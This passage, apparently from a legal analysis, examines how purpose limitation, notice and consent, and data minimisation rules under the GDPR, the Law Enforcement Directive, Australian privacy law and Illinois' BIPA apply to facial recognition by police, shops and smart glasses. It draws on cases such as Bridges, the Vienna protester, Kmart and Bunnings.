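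If the gym had told its members at the start that it took photographs for "security", it would have broken the purpose limitation rule from the beginning, because "security" is not a specified purpose. But it could still have claimed that scanning for banned people was part of the original purpose, and so never run the compatibility test. WSGR Data Advisor's *European regulators opine on purpose limitation principle* (2013) lists descriptions that the Working Party advised companies to avoid, including "marketing", "further research" and "IT-security". Companies should break general purposes into sub-purposes instead. This reading of the law is hard to fault, but it has practical weaknesses. The Working Party's opinion does not bind courts, no formula determines how specific a purpose has to be, and a vague notice stays in place until a regulator reads it.

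The templates in a gallery contain nothing about why they were made, so the same template can be used to open a door or find a face in a crowd. Gültekin-Várkonyi calls such shifts in purpose function creep, and describes a facial recognition system whose developers obtained consent for a purpose connected with the pandemic. An operator later used the same data, about a million records, to identify problem gamblers. The technology also gives operators a reason to look for more photographs. India's tender for a national police system calls for software that can match faces despite changes of angle, age, hairstyle and beard. Arnold, Bhatnagar and colleagues point out in *Use of Facial Recognition Technologies for Law Enforcement* that this requires varied reference pictures, and they ask where the police will get them.

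A defender of purpose limitation can fairly reply that most data can be put to new uses. A telephone number collected for deliveries also works for advertising, and the law deals with this by restricting what people do with the number. An organisation can likewise keep separate face galleries for separate purposes, limit who may search them and record the reason for each search. But a face gallery has many more possible new uses than a list of telephone numbers. Someone can search it with a picture of a stranger taken from across the street, whereas the list is of little use to a person who does not already have a name or number to look up.

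*Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* (Rochel, 2026) reports an allegation that a police officer in the German city of Ulm, while investigating pro-Palestinian activists, also used facial recognition to identify uninvolved participants in a demonstration. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, considers this unlawful and accuses the police of fishing for suspects. If the allegation is true, the officer needed no new database or software to extend the searches from suspects to uninvolved people.

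### New purposes by statute

Legislatures can change the purpose of a gallery more thoroughly than any controller can. Besides the exception in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, the Law Enforcement Directive has a lenient rule for reuse within policing. Under its Article 4(2), police may process data for a new policing purpose if the law authorises it and the processing is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. They do not have to consider the GDPR's five factors. Police can therefore lawfully use a photograph taken to identify a shoplifter in a murder inquiry. Few people would object to that, but the same rule applies when the new purpose is to monitor protests.

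The United Kingdom has gone further since leaving the EU. Article 8A of its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* repeats the EU's factors for judging compatibility, but also lists purposes that count as compatible without weighing those factors. One is detecting or investigating crime, if the processing is necessary for that purpose. A British gym would therefore not have to consider whether its members expected it to give their photographs to the police, though it could still ask whether the police need all 3,000.

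However, EU law restricts the legislature too. A law that limits people's rights under Article 23 of the GDPR must, where relevant, contain specific provisions on its purposes, the kinds of data, the safeguards and the storage periods. Article 8(2) of the Directive requires national police laws to specify at least the objectives of the processing, the data and the purposes, and Article 10 allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. Constitutions also impose limits. When the German government proposed letting police search the internet for faces, experts told a parliamentary hearing in September 2026 that the bills were unconstitutional, according to Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026).

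A vote in parliament also differs from function creep because legislators announce the new purpose, opponents argue against it, and courts can review it. Even someone who thinks a particular law unwise can prefer this process to letting the police decide for themselves. But anyone who defends purpose limitation in this way concedes that, for police use, its protection depends mostly on the tests of necessity and precision, and therefore on judges willing to apply them.

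### Reuse that nobody sees

A person whose photograph is included in a search doesn't notice unless the search produces a match, and often not even then, so she has no letter or decision to challenge. In *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector*, Engel found that only 53 of the 1.6 million decisions in a German legal database mention the German word for facial recognition. He suggests that this may be because German authorities have seldom used the technology, but the number would also be low if searches were hidden from the people affected.

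People have a legal right to ask controllers, including the police, what data they hold about them and what they have done with it. The Directive also requires police to keep logs that show who consulted a record, when and why, and a regulator can ask for these logs without waiting for a complaint. These powers are useful, but the right of access helps only people who are suspicious enough to ask, and police may restrict their answer to protect an investigation.

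### Biega and Finck's defence

In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, the computer scientist Biega and the lawyer Finck (2021) reject the claim that purpose limitation is obsolete. They quote the legal scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, who wrote that "the principle of purpose limitation will have to be abandoned" because of big data and connected devices, and others who argue that data must be reused "over and over again" to reach their potential. Biega and Finck studied systems that profile people, personalise services or make decisions about individuals. They found that such systems could often work with far less data than they use, since each additional batch improves the results by less than the one before.

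They say four practical obstacles make the two principles hard to apply. Nobody has settled how to measure legal requirements in a computer system, and practitioners lack concrete guidance. Using less data can make a system less fair to some groups. Developers cannot easily remove personal data, including faces, from a trained model. And authorities do not enforce the law enough. Researchers and regulators can work on all of these, so the authors have a fair case that critics have mistaken neglect of the principles for proof that they cannot be applied.

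How well this reasoning applies to faces depends on the purpose. It works well for the gym that wants to spot 40 banned members, because 40 templates are enough and storing templates of the other 2,960 members adds nothing. It works badly for a police force trying to identify unknown suspects. Any additional face could belong to the next suspect, so the gallery becomes more useful as it grows, even if false matches grow with it. An engineer can measure how much data a purpose requires only after somebody has defined the purpose narrowly. Biega and Finck's answer is therefore stronger against the claim that purpose limits are technically unworkable than against the worry that governments will choose broad purposes.

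### Driving licences and police records

American driving licence photographs show what happens without an effective purpose limit. State offices photograph drivers to issue licences. Gültekin-Várkonyi describes how the FBI's FACE Services unit uses facial recognition to search these photographs, along with passport and visa pictures. The result is, in effect, a biometric database made up mainly of law-abiding Americans, who do not know they are in it.

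The practice would do poorly under the five factors. A driving test has little to do with a criminal investigation, people who need to drive cannot refuse the photograph, and a false match can lead to arrest. But no general data protection statute requires a state licensing office to consider these factors. The Privacy Act has its own compatibility rule, but that rule binds only federal agencies, and driving licences are issued by the states. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 covers licence photographs, but it lets any government agency, including the police, obtain them for its official functions.

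German law has kept police photographs separate from identity photographs. The research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag, noted in 2025 that police could so far compare photographs of wanted people only with pictures in police databases, such as those taken when officers book a suspect. The government bills of 2026 would relax this rule, but it shows that a country can use facial recognition to solve crimes without searching everyone else's identity photographs.

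Even for police records, German authorities have disagreed about how specific the law must be. After the riots at the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, the city's police ran facial recognition over a large collection of photographs and video, and stored templates of the people in it, most of them bystanders. The city's data protection commissioner, HmbBfDI (2018), ordered the police to delete this reference database because it lacked a specific legal basis. The police sued, and VG Hamburg, the city's administrative court, annulled the order in October 2019. It accepted that a general clause on strictly necessary processing could support the database. The police deleted the database the following year, when they no longer needed it for prosecutions. The regulator and the court considered the same Directive and the same facts, but disagreed on whether a purpose as general as police work, combined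 with a necessity test, is specific enough.

### Bridges and the discretion of officers

The Court of Appeal in England and Wales faced a similar question in *Bridges v. South Wales Police* in 2020. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged the force's live scanning on a shopping street and at a protest outside an arms fair, and the High Court had ruled for the force. Data protection law applied throughout, and the Data Protection Act 2018 includes a purpose limitation rule for the police. The force also had a government code on surveillance cameras and its own written policies.

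The Court of Appeal held that all of these together left officers too much discretion over whom they could put on a watch list and where they could scan. The force's policy allowed it to list people wanted on warrants and people suspected of crimes, but also people about whom it wanted intelligence, which could include almost anyone. Nothing set clear criteria for choosing a location. The court concluded that the scanning was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. It also found fault with the force's data protection impact assessment, because the force had wrongly assumed that its scanning satisfied Article 8.

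*Bridges* is a clear example of purpose limitation fitting facial recognition poorly. The police force's purpose was to find people on its watchlists, and the statute required it to keep to that purpose. This constrained the force very little as long as it could put anyone on a list. A properly "specified" purpose would arguably have named the categories of people and places, so that the principle itself contained the requirement to name them. That reading is reasonable, but neither the force nor the High Court had adopted it, and human rights law was needed to make the requirement effective.

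The court did not consider these particular deployments disproportionate, and it accepted that police policies could provide the missing criteria without an Act of Parliament. The force rewrote its policies and later resumed scanning.

### The EU Court's rulings on police biometrics

The Court of Justice of the European Union has addressed the same problem at the stage when police collect the data. In case C-205/21, decided in January 2023, a person accused of belonging to a tax fraud ring refused to let Bulgarian police take photographs, fingerprints and a DNA sample. Bulgarian law required these from everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The Court held that the Directive does not allow such systematic collection unless the authority must check whether it is strictly necessary in each case. It added that the authority may not define its purposes too generally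 for anyone to assess that necessity.

The same Bulgarian case came back as C-80/23, which the Court decided in November 2024. The Bulgarian judges had asked whether a court could carry out the missing assessment when the police applied for permission to collect the data by force. The Court said that it could not, and that the police authority must make the assessment itself and be able to demonstrate it.

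Both judgments concern taking data from a suspect, not searching a gallery, and neither involves facial recognition software. They are still the best answer to the premise that a controller can rely on a purpose as broad as "security". Under a binding interpretation, such a purpose is now too vague for police biometrics in the EU. The Hamburg court ruled in 2019 without this guidance, and the general clause it relied on would be harder to defend today.

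### The protester in the Vienna police records

In March 2023 police in Vienna stopped a man at a protest against a gas industry conference. He declined to identify himself, so officers photographed him and later used software to compare the picture with the central police identification records. Prosecutors opened proceedings against him but eventually dropped them, as they did for all 165 climate activists involved. The Austrian privacy organisation epicenter.works, which took up his case, describes it in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. The records held the faces of more than 600,000 people in March 2020, according to the Austrian news site VOL.AT. That was about one in fifteen of the country's population.

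The Interior Ministry relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, which permits the police to compare identification data. Legislators had written it for fingerprint records, and it does not mention facial recognition. epicenter.works argued that this was not specific enough for Article 8 of the Directive, citing C-80/23. It also argued, under Article 11 on automated decisions, that the law itself must contain safeguards, whereas the police had pointed to their internal procedures. By its account, the Austrian data protection authority accepted both arguments. The Article 8 argument is stronger, because Article 11 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and police who have an officer check each candidate match could deny making such decisions.

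News.at's *Einsatz von Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo rechtswidrig* (2026), a report by the press agency APA, confirms that the authority called the comparison particularly intrusive and found that Austrian law currently provides no sufficient basis for it. APA has seen the decision. On that reasoning, earlier comparisons by the police were unlawful too.

The search was mild compared with the others described here. Police had stopped this man and suspected him of an offence, he would not give his name, and they compared his face with records that exist to identify people. They did not scan a crowd or use driving-licence photographs. The search might well pass the five-factor test, because the records were used for almost the same purpose as before, though by a new method. Officers usually have to take a fingerprint from a person in front of them or find one at a scene, but they can run a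 face comparison with a photograph from any source. Purpose limitation in its usual form is poor at detecting such a change. The authority caught it because the Directive requires the legislature itself to specify what police may do with which data.

The decision therefore counts against the view that general data protection law cannot reach police facial recognition. But it came six years after Austrian police began comparing faces in this way in 2020. Several political parties had questioned the legal basis in parliament, and the ministry had replied that it saw no problem. The man learned of the search only because he asked the police what they had done with his data. VOL.AT reported his complaint in November 2025 and the decision became public the following July, so the authority moved fairly quickly once somebody complained. Most of the delay came earlier, when the practice continued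 because no affected person knew enough to challenge it, although parliament knew of it in outline. This enforcement gap exists largely because people cannot see when their stored faces are reused.

According to EDRi's *Greece’s AI Smart Policing system ruled unlawful after €4 million public spending*, the Greek police signed a contract in 2019 for 1,000 portable devices that could recognise faces and fingerprints. Greece's data protection authority ruled the programme unlawful only after the police had deployed it.

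A ruling that facial recognition searches lacked a legal basis can come too late to prevent harm to the people searched. epicenter.works points to an Austrian whom facial recognition software wrongly identified as the head of a criminal gang. News.at reports that he spent two months in custody in Serbia on a warrant from prosecutors in Graz, who relied on footage from a supermarket camera.

The Austrian authority suggested that a valid law could limit comparisons to certain offences or urgent cases, require prior approval from a court or an independent body, set strict rules on access and data transfers, and make police consider less intrusive methods and the risk of discrimination. epicenter.works wants the police to stop using the software until such a law exists. The decision was not final when APA reported it, and the ministry had four weeks to challenge it before the Federal Administrative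 Court. No appeal had become public by early December 2026. If the decision stands, parliament can still make the same search lawful, but the law will have to specify which crimes it covers and who controls its use.

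## Notice and consent for people who cannot avoid the camera

The protester in Vienna learned that police had searched for his face only because he asked. Under data protection law, whoever collects personal data is supposed to tell the person without being asked, and sometimes must get their consent first. Both duties assume that the collector and the person have some contact. A shopper who walks under a camera may have no contact with whoever operates it, and she may have nowhere else to shop.

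### What a controller must tell people

The GDPR has two articles on notice, and which one applies depends on the source of the data. Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person herself. When it collects the data, the controller must tell her, among other things, who it is, what the data are for, which legal ground it relies on, who will receive the data, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. Article 14 covers data from any other source, such as a website. The controller must also say which kinds of data it holds and where it got them, but it usually has up to a month to give notice.

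Filming someone counts as collecting data from them, even if they only walk past. The Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2025 in case C-422/24, which concerned body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm. Controllers can put the main points of the required notice on a sign that people can read before they come into view, and the rest in a leaflet or on a website.

Article 13 requires a controller to inform people unless they already have the information or a national law restricts the duty. Article 14 allows more exceptions. Its paragraph 5(b) excuses a controller if informing people "proves impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort", or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. This exception applies in particular to research, statistics and archives, but is not limited to them. A controller that relies on it must still take steps to protect people,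 including making the information public.

A shop therefore cannot argue that it has too many customers to inform, though a company that copies photographs from the web can try to make that argument. In 2019 the Polish data protection authority rejected it from Bisnode, a company that had taken the details of some 6 million people from public business registers. Bisnode emailed the people whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the others, because letters would have cost too much. The authority fined it about €220,000 because it held postal addresses for many of the people it had not emailed. Of the roughly 90,000 people who did get an email, more than 12,000 objected, so individual notice can make a difference. A company with ten million photographs of strangers has a better excuse than Bisnode only because it usually has no addresses at all. A regulator could answer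 that a company that chooses to collect data on such a scale should not benefit from the difficulty of informing people, but the wording of paragraph 5(b) leaves room for argument.

Police have a lighter duty to notify people. The Law Enforcement Directive requires them to publish general information about what they do with data, but they have to inform individuals only in specific cases. Even then, national law may allow them to delay or withhold this information to protect an investigation.

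### When consent is valid

Article 4(11) of the GDPR sets four conditions for consent.

- Freely given: the person can refuse, or later withdraw, without suffering for it. Recital 43 doubts that consent is free where there is a clear imbalance of power, as between a citizen and a public authority.
- Specific: she agrees to a particular purpose, not to whatever the controller may think of later.
- Informed: she knows at least who is asking and why.
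- Unambiguous: she makes a statement or takes some clear affirmative action.

Where Article 9 applies, consent must also be explicit. The controller must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it.

Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video surveillance, walking into an area with a warning sign does not count as consent, because it is not an affirmative action. The guidelines say an office building may lawfully open its doors by facial recognition for people who have explicitly agreed, provided that everyone else can use a badge or key. The camera should start only when someone presses a button, because otherwise it would also make facial templates of people who had not agreed.

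A shop that scans everyone who comes in cannot meet these conditions, so it would need another exception from the Article 9 list.

### The argument that faces are beyond consent

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the approach behind these rules privacy self-management. The law gives people information and choices, and leaves them to weigh the benefits and harms. Solove thinks even rational, well-informed people cannot do this well, because too many organisations hold data about them and much of the harm comes from data being combined later in ways nobody could assess at the time. The dilemma he describes is that more consent rules will not give people real control, but limiting what they may consent to takes decisions away from them.

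In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), philosopher Evan Selinger and law professor Woodrow Hartzog argue that nobody can validly consent to facial surveillance, because its risks to the individual are too opaque and because individual decisions do not protect shared interests. Their case, together with related work, depends on four conditions for valid consent that consent to facial recognition often fails to meet.

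Asking for consent requires contact with the person whose face will be scanned. In *Facial Recognition Technology: a guide to assessing the privacy risks* (2026), the Australian regulator, the OAIC, says that consent in shops is most workable where the business can reach each person before they arrive, for example through a booking or a membership, and is often impractical otherwise. But Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Kind (2025), pointed out in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* that the discount chain could have engaged with customers at the entrance and again at the returns counter. In shops, then, obtaining consent is harder than giving notice. Both are difficult when police search old footage or a company copies photographs, because the people pictured are not present to be told or asked.

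Consent is also invalid unless the person has an alternative. A customer who dislikes one shop's cameras can go to another, but this helps only if the other shop does not scan faces. Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) reports trials by Coles and Woolworths, Australia's two largest supermarket chains. If both adopted the technology everywhere, people in many towns could hardly avoid it. A regulator can insist that an operator offer an alternative, such as a badge or key. That works for a locked door, where the operator controls both ways in, but people who refuse to be scanned on a public street have no separate route to take.

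Consent is informed only if people can know what they are agreeing to. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), observe that a notice short enough to read omits important details, while a complete one is too long to understand. They add that the value of large datasets often lies in uses the collector has not yet thought of and so cannot disclose. Face templates raise the same problem because an operator can reuse them for many kinds of search. Where purpose limitation works, people do not need to foresee every possible use, because the controller is restricted to the purpose it stated. Patients similarly agree to operations without understanding all of the surgery. But the person who gives consent cannot check whether the controller keeps to its stated purpose.

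The last condition is that one person's decision should affect only that person. Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "the tyranny of the minority" for cases where a few people disclose information about themselves and analysts then infer the same things about everyone who resembles them. Selinger and Hartzog are concerned with obscurity, the ordinary protection people have in public because strangers cannot easily find out who they are. Each person who accepts facial surveillance helps make it normal and cheap, and someone who refuses cannot stop this alone.

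Barocas and Nissenbaum's point applies only partly to faces. A system cannot identify a woman from other people's templates. It needs at least one picture of her, so refusing to join a gallery protects her if the operator respects her refusal and has no other photograph of her. Refusing to contribute training data does not protect her in the same way, because a network trained on a million volunteers works just as well on people who refused to take part. Selinger and Hartzog's point is harder to answer, although it shows only that consent is not enough. A legislature can require consent and also ban some uses outright, as it does with dangerous work.

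### The register in Skellefteå

In autumn 2018 an upper secondary school in Skellefteå, northern Sweden, tried using facial recognition to take attendance. For three weeks a camera recognised 22 pupils as they entered the classroom. Their guardians had given explicit consent, and pupils could decline to take part. The school knew everyone concerned, could explain the system to them and could keep a paper register for anyone who declined, so the trial met several of the conditions that critics consider impossible.

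In August 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a municipal board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) over a school's use of facial recognition to take attendance, even though the school had obtained consent. Pupils depend on their school for grades and other things, and they cannot refuse to have their attendance taken. The authority concluded that this imbalance was too great for consent to be free. It also found that the school had collected more data than it needed and had not properly assessed the risks beforehand. In February 2020 a French court annulled a plan for facial recognition at the gates of two secondary schools, in Marseille and Nice, where the region had also intended to rely on signed consent forms.

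Both decisions rejected signed consent because of who was asking for it, which counts against the complaint that consent under the GDPR is a formality. They also illustrate Solove's dilemma, since parents who understood the trial and liked it lost the option. Most people would accept that loss for a class register, because a teacher can count the students instead.

### The signs at Kmart and Bunnings

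Kmart and the hardware chain Bunnings, both owned by the Australian company Wesfarmers, scanned their customers' faces. Kmart did so in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022 to catch people who claimed refunds for goods they had not bought. It captured five or six images of every customer at the entrance, and as many again at the returns counter. Bunnings ran its system in 62 stores between November 2018 and November 2021 to find people it linked to violence or serious theft.

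Australian law, like the GDPR, requires consent for biometric data unless an exception applies, and separately requires reasonable steps to inform people. The two chains had put up notices, but none was adequate.

| Notice | What it told customers | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bunnings, first entry notice | That the store used video surveillance | It did not mention facial recognition |
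| Bunnings, later entry notice | That video surveillance "may include facial recognition" | "May" did not tell customers that the store was doing it, and the notice gave no purpose |
| Kmart, entry notice | That CCTV coverage "includes facial recognition technology" | It gave no purpose or consequences, and went up late |
| Kmart, privacy poster | That Kmart protects privacy and has a policy online | It did not mention facial recognition |

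Kind found no evidence that Kmart had asked for consent, and she refused to infer it from customers walking past a sign. Kmart argued that it did not have to notify people who matched nobody on its list, because it could not identify them, and that notifying those who did match would have been unreasonable. She rejected both arguments. Kmart's own internal check in September 2021 had found no notices at the test sites, and by then one store had been scanning faces for 15 months. Under a staff guide, employees were "under no circumstances" to tell customers about the technology. Kind held that Kmart should have displayed prominent notices at both the entrance and the returns counter, stating that it used facial recognition, why it did so and what the consequences were for customers.

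The OAIC's *Bunnings determination* summarises Kind's 2024 decision that Bunnings had neither obtained consent nor qualified for an exception, and had failed to inform its customers properly. Bunnings appealed, and on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal reversed her decision on consent but upheld it on notice. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* explains that the tribunal accepted two exceptions, one for dealing with unlawful activity and one for preventing serious threats to safety. Both depended on Bunnings reasonably believing that scanning everyone was necessary, which is a question of data minimisation.

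The tribunal rejected Bunnings' signs as adequate notice. National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the word "may" "did not positively convey" what Bunnings was doing. The system deleted the templates of unmatched customers after about four milliseconds, but the tribunal held that it had still collected them, so Bunnings had to notify everyone who entered. The company had also left facial recognition out of its privacy policy, arguing that a mention would warn offenders, but the tribunal thought a warning might deter them. InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026) reports that the company's managing director accepted the criticism of its signs and customer information.

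Kind did not appeal, and wrote in OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* that retailers should treat the ruling as a case study, not as permission to go ahead. Kmart's challenge to her other decision is due to be heard in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

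Under the ruling, a shop with a serious enough problem must tell customers about the scanning but does not need their consent. *Bunnings v OAIC*, a commentary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the failures on notice and governance as the easiest for a company to fix, which is true of the signs. iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027* reports that the company will start in South Australia. It will tell customers as they enter, according to Daffey (2026) in *Tom Elliott questions how Bunnings will enforce facial recognition rollout*. A customer who reads the new sign and objects has no choice but to leave.

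The exception for serious threats applies only where obtaining consent is unreasonable or impracticable. In the Bunnings case, both sides agreed that asking every customer was impracticable. A system that scans thousands of people without stopping them will nearly always meet this condition, unlike one that asks each person to press a button. For such a system, only the other conditions, a serious threat and a reasonable belief that the scanning is necessary, restrain the shop.

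### Readers other than shoppers

Even so, a sign that shoppers ignore can be useful, because journalists, campaigners and regulators read it too. The consumer group CHOICE photographed the warnings at Kmart's entrances, one of which The New Daily (2025) reproduces, and published a report on facial recognition in shops. In July, after that report, OAIC (2022) announced investigations into Kmart and Bunnings. Kmart switched its system off within four days of the OAIC starting to investigate it. Before the signs went up, five Kmart stores had been scanning faces and no regulator had stepped in.

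The sign therefore gave a consumer group enough information to act on, even though it told shoppers too little. Notice can serve this purpose even if nobody understands every future use or has another shop to go to, so the arguments of Solove and of Selinger and Hartzog hardly apply. But it depends on an organisation with the time to visit shops and a regulator willing to act, and the process is slow. Kind's decision on Kmart came three years after the report. Companies also have an incentive to hide what they do, since an honest sign attracts an investigation that a secretive company may escape. Fines for missing signs would correct this, but Kind only ordered Kmart to stop, apologise, publish a statement and eventually destroy the data.

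### What BIPA requires

Illinois has the strongest test of notice and consent, because people there can enforce the rules themselves. Under BIPA, before a private company collects a person's face geometry, fingerprint or similar data, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must publish a schedule for keeping and destroying the data, and destroy the data once the purpose is fulfilled or three years after its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, may disclose the data only with consent or in a few listed cases, and must store the data with reasonable care. The Act exempts many financial institutions.

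Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally, or for their actual losses if those are higher. Privacy cases often fail because the plaintiff cannot prove harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation itself was enough to sue, without proof of further harm.

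In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company violates the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act every time it scans someone without a written release. If a firm has no releases from its 100 employees, and they clock in and out by face 250 days a year, it commits 100 × 250 × 2 = 50,000 violations a year. At $1,000 each, that comes to $50 million. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court noted that judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider the matter.

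The legislature amended the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. The firm in the example would now owe 100 × $1,000 = $100,000, however many days it had been scanning. The amendment also allows electronic signatures. Federal judges at first disagreed about whether it applied to lawsuits already under way.

### What the lawsuits changed

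Facebook paid the largest BIPA settlement, $650 million, over a feature that recognised people in uploaded photographs and suggested their names. About 1.6 million claimants each received roughly $400. Google settled a similar case about its photo service for $100 million, and Snap paid $35 million over the filters in its app. The railway company BNSF lost the first BIPA case to reach a jury, which concerned truck drivers' fingerprints. The judge later set aside the $228 million in damages that followed the verdict, and BNSF settled for $75 million. Clearview AI also settled, though its settlement took an unusual form.

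Several companies changed their products. In November 2021, some months after a judge approved its settlement, Facebook announced that it would switch off face recognition worldwide and delete the templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so BIPA was probably one reason among several. Other companies kept features or products out of Illinois. Google's Nest cameras do not offer familiar-face recognition there, and Amazon's Ring excluded Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland when it introduced a similar function for its doorbells in December 2025. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the dog recognises its owners.

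The doorbell shows that a consent rule can protect people even when they cannot practically give consent. The owner can sign a release, but the postman, the neighbours and their children cannot practically do so before they come to the door. Since the makers could not ask these people, they left facial recognition out. Selinger and Hartzog claim that consent to facial surveillance is impossible. If they are right, a strict consent rule protects people by prohibiting companies from using it. Australian law lost this effect for Bunnings once an exception replaced consent.

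BIPA protects people far less where the company can easily ask for consent. Its definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so an Illinois warehouse can refuse to hire anyone who will not sign. Such consent would rarely count as free under the GDPR, and the Swedish authority rejected consent obtained with much less pressure. BIPA's standard of consent is therefore weaker than the GDPR's, but its strength is enforcement. Texas has had a comparable statute since 2009, but only the attorney general can sue under it, and the first case came in 2022. Meta settled that case for $1.4 billion, so a public enforcer can be just as formidable once it decides to act.

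In his chapter on BIPA in the collection edited by Kak, Hartzog similarly credits the right to sue with much of the Act's success but doubts that rules based on individual consent are enough for biometric technology. The record in Illinois supports him on both points, though he may underrate the unintended effects of a consent rule, such as the withdrawal of the doorbells.

### Glasses that recognise strangers

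A sign can warn people about a fixed camera in a shop, but someone wearing a camera can identify them without any such notice. In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated this with I-XRAY, a system built entirely from components already on the market. They streamed video from a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to a computer, which ran the faces of passers-by through PimEyes, a public face search engine. A language model then picked out names from the pages PimEyes found, and the system looked up addresses and telephone numbers. The students tried it on strangers on the underground and did not release the code.

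In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was planning to add facial recognition to its glasses, possibly that year, under the internal name "Name Tag". The company was reportedly considering whether the feature should recognise only people the wearer was connected to on Meta's services, or also strangers with public accounts.

The glasses have a small light that shows when they are recording. The Irish and Italian data protection authorities asked in 2021 whether anyone had tested that people notice it, and in 2025 the news site 404 Media found a hobbyist who disabled it for $60. Even if the light works, a passer-by learns only that the camera is on, not that the glasses are looking up her name, who receives her data or how to object. Article 13 requires someone to tell her all of this, which might be the wearer, the manufacturer or both. A wearer could claim the GDPR's exemption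 for purely personal activity, but the Court of Justice refused it in 2014 to a Czech homeowner, František Ryneš, whose security camera also covered the street. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover using the glasses to recognise an old colleague at a private party.

A manufacturer might try to solve the problem by recognising only people who had signed up, which would give those people a real choice. But to find out whether a stranger on the pavement is one of them, the glasses must make a template of her face and compare it with theirs. On the EDPB's reasoning about the hotel and its important guests, she would also have to give explicit consent, and in Illinois the company would need her written release before the glasses scanned her face.

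## Data minimisation and the scanning of everyone to find a few

Glasses that recognise only registered users must measure strangers' faces to find those users, and a police camera looking for one wanted man must measure the face of everyone who walks past. Data minimisation seems the obvious objection to both. How far it restricts them depends on who defines their purpose and on whether using less data reduces the risk.

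### Adequate, relevant and necessary

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Suppose a shop wants to recognise 40 people it has banned for theft.

- Adequate: the data are good enough for the purpose. A blurred side view of a thief is inadequate if it leads staff to stop other customers.
- Relevant: the data have a real connection with the purpose. A thief's religion does not help anyone to recognise him.
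- Limited to what is necessary: the controller could not reasonably achieve the purpose with less. If three photographs of each thief are enough, the shop may not keep thirty.

Police in London work under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. Like the Law Enforcement Directive, the Act uses the slightly looser wording "adequate, relevant and not excessive", but it also requires the processing of biometric data to be strictly necessary.

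The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), which concerns airports, divides the last requirement into two tests. A method fails the necessity test if a less intrusive one would achieve the same objective as effectively. It fails the proportionality test if the harm to people's rights is out of proportion to the benefit, even if no other method would work. Article 25 of the GDPR applies minimisation to the amount of data, how long the controller stores them and how many people can access them.

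### The circular test

Critics object that the controller chooses the purpose and then measures necessity against its own choice. Suppose police want to arrest 20 named people. They could visit known addresses or talk to relatives, so scanning a shopping street may well be unnecessary. But if they define the purpose of the same scan as spotting any wanted person who walks down the street on Saturday, scanning every face becomes necessary almost by definition, because the software must make a template of each face before it can check for a match.

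The words "as effectively" add to the difficulty, because a controller can reject nearly any alternative as less effective. Officers who stand on the corner with printed photographs, for example, intrude less on passers-by, but they are slower and miss more people.

Defenders of data minimisation can point to two limits on scanning everyone to find a few. A purpose must be specific, and the Court of Justice has ruled out very general purposes for police biometrics. Regulators can also find scanning disproportionate even if they accept that nothing else would work. However, the law does not say how many people may be scanned to make one arrest. The Australian regulator and the tribunal that reviewed its Bunnings decision considered the same stores and thefts but disagreed about whether the scanning was justified.

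### A crowd of 100,000

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, of whom 20 are on the watch list, and the system gives one false alert per 10,000 faces. It would give about 10 false alerts and scan 5,000 faces for each wanted person present.

Suppose a system scans a crowd of 100,000 people, 20 of whom are wanted. If it recognises 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 other people, officers receive 26 alerts, of which 38% point to the wrong person. The system wrongly flags only 0.01% of the faces it scans, but wanted people are so rare in the crowd that even a few errors make up a large share of the alerts. If only two people in the crowd were wanted, there would still be about 10 false alerts and at most two correct ones, and the system would scan 50,000 faces for each wanted person.

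A better network would produce fewer false alerts, but it would still scan 5,000 faces for each wanted person present, because that ratio depends only on who is in the crowd.

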